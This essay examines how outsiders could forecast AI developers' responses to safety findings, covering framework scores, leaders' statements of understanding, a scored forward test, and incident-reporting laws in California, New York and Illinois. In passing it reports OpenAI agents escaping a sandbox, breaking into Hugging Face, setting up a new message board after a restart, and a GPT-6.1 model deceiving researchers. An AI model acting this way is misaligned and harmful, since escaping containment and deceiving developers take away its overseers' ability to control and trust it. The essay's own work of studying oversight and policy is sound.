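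Nobody knows how many containment failures AI developers have had. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that Google DeepMind, Meta and others had disclosed none when OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, but that they may still have had some. Meta disclosed an incident soon afterward.

Hindsight also affects how researchers classify the cases they do find. A researcher who knows about the break-in may search executives' earlier statements until they find some sign of inattention. Researchers can avoid this only by rating the evidence before they know what happened next.

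### What outsiders could measure

AI leaders publish many essays, posts and interviews, so researchers could count how often they discuss safety, much as Kaplan counted references to optics in shareholder letters. But a chief executive who often writes about superintelligence may still ignore alerts from an internal network. Warnings of danger can also attract investors. And if forecasters relied on such counts, a company could raise its score by publishing more essays about safety.

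The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its most advanced models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This gives statements covered by the law more weight as evidence, but lawyers may respond by making public statements vaguer, which would reduce their value as data.

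A list of who attends decision meetings would measure attention more directly, and some companies publish part of one. G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, names the four officials on its AI governance board. Google DeepMind used to name three councils that could review its decisions, but Stelling and colleagues found that a later version of its framework refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Even a complete list would show only who could have heard a warning, not whether anyone raised one.

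Mission statements are a poor way to forecast changes at a single company because they rarely change. OpenAI's mission was the same when staff restarted the hacking tests on July 7 and when it paused training later that summer. Hiring varies more, and researchers could track what share of new staff work on safety and where new staff worked previously. They would have to use figures from before each finding, because a later count would partly measure the company's response. OpenAI, for example, reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work after the break-in.

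Commitment seems easier to observe because companies announce release dates and computing contracts, and outsiders often know who started a program. But contracts also give companies an ordinary incentive to continue, so the more useful measure is whether the person deciding how to respond to a safety finding also approved the program. At companies still run by their founders, that person will nearly always have approved it, so the measure varies too little to improve a forecast.

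### What the framework scores can and cannot show

A developer's written rules might predict its next response better than its leaders' essays do. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published the most detailed attempt to score these rules. They used 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governing the process. On each criterion, a developer's rules could score from 0%, if they did not mention the subject, to 100%.

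Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so higher scores were achievable.

Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept in terms outsiders could check. This weakness matters especially for forecasting because, if a framework forbids "severe" risk without defining it, two careful readers can expect opposite decisions about the same test result.

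The scores are based on documents, and Stelling and colleagues say clearly that conduct may differ. A company may have better practices than it publishes, or may break its promises. For example, xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, a report on the model's testing and limits. The scoring also credits a company for having a threshold, even one too high to catch anything dangerous.

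Even when a rule is clear, outsiders have trouble checking whether a developer followed it, because they usually can't inspect what the company did before a release. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards against misaligned behavior that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the group claimed only that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place.

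Written rules can also change quickly. Anthropic's score of 34% was for its May 2025 policy, and the company removed its commitment to pause in February 2026. The two leading companies scored within one point of each other but responded very differently to the Hugging Face break-in, although this isn't a fair test because only one of them had caused it. Still, nobody has shown that companies with higher scores respond more strongly to bad news.

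### Asking leaders to show that they understand

Researchers could learn more if leaders recorded what they believed when they made a decision. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They worry that decision-makers have too little time to examine the evidence, and that AI can now write a convincing safety document that no person fully understands.

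Under their proposal, the decision-maker writes a Personal Understanding Statement, claiming to understand enough to make a particular decision. It covers four subjects: the decision itself, why the company has framed it that way, the system and its surroundings, and the argument that the system is safe. For each subject, the decision-maker must show that he or she can explain it, reason about it, make predictions from it, challenge it, and revise it when new evidence arrives. The decision-maker also lists what he or she does not understand and says whether that matters.

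Asking leaders for predictions may be most useful. Before OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, someone could have asked the responsible leaders to write down how the agents would behave once the repairs were in place. Leaders who thought they had fixed an ordinary security problem would probably not have predicted that agents would create a new message board, as they did the day after the restart. The failed prediction would have given the leaders a reason to stop and given investigators good evidence that the leaders had misperceived the danger.

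Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fictional robotics company's decision about whether to let an AI agent write code for robots that work alongside people, and to the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that it exposed gaps in the safety argument. But they designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding and did not give them to anyone, so there is no evidence yet that a good result leads to better decisions.

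Leaders might also have staff or an AI model prepare their answers. A leader who fully understood a danger could pass every test and still continue because of competition. The method could therefore show when a leader has misunderstood the evidence, but could not by itself predict what a well-informed leader would do.

### A forward test

Independent researchers could fairly test managerial cognition as a predictor by using it to forecast how developers will respond to new safety evidence, then comparing the results with simpler forecasts. The test would have five steps.

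1. **Record every finding that meets a fixed rule.** The rule might cover all outside evaluators' reports and all threshold results in developers' technical reports. Researchers who chose findings from the news would again collect mostly failures.
2. **Rate its severity.** The raters should know what the evidence showed, but nothing about the company's response.
3. **Make two forecasts.** Each gives a probability for every level of response, from no action to a change of strategy, within a set period such as 90 days. Both forecasters see the finding and its severity rating. The baseline adds only competition and legal exposure, such as how close rivals are and whether prosecutors are investigating. The fuller forecast adds measures of attention, labels, identity and commitment.
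4. **Lock the forecasts.** The researchers publish them, or deposit them with someone independent, before the response is known.
5. **Classify the response.** People who have not seen the forecasts decide which level the company reached.

The baseline needs to be strong. If it left out a planned share offering or a pending lawsuit, the fuller forecast could outperform it by picking up these incentives indirectly. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand to include contracts and promises to investors in the baseline.

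Companies often announce a finding and their response together, which leaves no time to forecast the response. OpenAI did so on August 7, when it said that Astra might have reached the Critical level and that it had paused some of the work. Researchers could prepare for such cases by making conditional forecasts, such as the chance that a company will pause work if its next model reaches a Critical threshold. They would score only the forecasts whose conditions were met.

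### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. If *f* is the forecast probability of an event, and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, the score is

*(f − o)²*

A perfect forecast scores 0, and a completely wrong one scores 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose two forecasters had estimated, for each of three findings, the chance that OpenAI would pause at least some work in response. The forecasts below are invented, but the outcomes are real, including the pause in some internal Astra work that Fortune reported in August.

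| Finding | Was there a pause? | Baseline forecast | Baseline score | Fuller forecast | Fuller score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra might be Critical | Yes | 30% | 0.49 | 60% | 0.16 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra deceived researchers | No, OpenAI canceled the release | 20% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 |
| An early GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused some requests | No, OpenAI supplied a corrected variant | 10% | 0.01 | 10% | 0.01 |
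| Average | | | 0.18 | | 0.14 |

The fuller forecast's average score is better by 0.04, because its better result on Astra outweighs its worse one on GPT-6.1. But if OpenAI had decided to continue all its work on Astra, the baseline would have scored better, with an average of 0.05 compared with 0.21 for the fuller forecast.

We can estimate how many findings a reliable comparison would need. Suppose the true chance of a pause is always 50%, the fuller forecast says so, and the baseline says 30%. When a pause happens, the fuller forecast does better by 0.24. When none happens, it does worse by 0.16. Its average advantage is again 0.04, but individual results vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.2. After *n* independent findings, the uncertainty in the average is 0.2 ÷ √*n*. It falls to half the advantage, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously, when

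*0.2 ÷ √n = 0.02*, so *n = 100*

If six developers each produced one usable finding every two months, collecting enough findings would take almost three years, and longer if the developers' decisions influenced each other. By then the companies might have new leaders and new laws to follow. The test could detect a large advantage sooner. If the baseline predicted 10% in the same example, 25 findings would be enough. The test might never detect a small advantage, but one that small would be of little practical use to a regulator.

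### Records from three state laws

New laws in California, New York and Illinois will supply some of the records such a test needs. All three apply to developers of the most advanced models and place the heaviest duties on large companies.

| State | Starting date | New records | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 1, 2026 | Safety frameworks, reasons for major changes to them, and reports on new models | The public |
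| California | January 1, 2026 | Incident reports, and regular summaries of risks from a developer's own use of its models | The state, in confidence |
| California | January 1, 2027 | Anonymized annual summaries of incidents | The legislature and governor |
| New York | January 1, 2027 | Incident reports and disclosure statements | A new state office |
| Illinois | January 1, 2027 | Disclosure statements | The state |
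| Illinois | January 1, 2028 | Safety frameworks and summaries of annual independent audits | The public |

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York will allow 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois also has a 72-hour limit, and both Illinois and California require a report within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger (Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026)). Illinois's frameworks and audits start later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's office will begin publishing annual reports in 2028, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

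California's public records should help most with forecasting. A developer that makes a major change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Researchers can then compare these dated explanations with what the company does later. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

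The incident reports will be less useful than they sound. California's definition covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic damage and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, but not deception during a test designed to produce it. At a hearing on August 10, a state emergency official said the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, and has since asked California for a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

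Most near misses will therefore stay out of the official record. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define an incident more broadly, as an event that caused or *could have* caused harm. A reporting system built on their definition would let researchers compare near misses with accidents, which prediction 5 requires.

Even a reported incident will reveal little about how managers thought. The reporting forms in California and New York cover the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model (IRMI lists New York's requirements). They don't cover who noticed the problem first, how staff labeled it or who decided to continue. Voluntary investigations can have the same gap. Mission Local reports that the outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face break-in agreed not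 to examine whether OpenAI had responded appropriately.

The public will see even less, because the law's incident section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from public records requests. The annual summaries will combine incidents without naming companies, so nobody could use them to score a forecast about a particular developer. The attorney general's yearly summary of employee reports, which also starts in 2027, will be anonymous too, according to PolicyRisk. Anonymity protects the employees, but it also hides whether a company acted on their reports.

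Illinois's audits will examine risks and safeguards, and could show whether a company follows its own rules. The public will get only a "high-level summary", due within 30 days of the company receiving the report, but state officials can request the full report (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

California may close some of these gaps. On November 18, 2026, the state recommended broader incident reporting and independent testing throughout a model's training and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature would have to turn these proposals into law. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Trust but Verify* that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

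Researchers may not get more data even if companies file more reports with the government. But state officials will know which company filed each report, so they could run the forward test themselves and publish the scores without releasing the reports. They would first need to also ask companies when staff first recorded the finding and what they decided to do about it.
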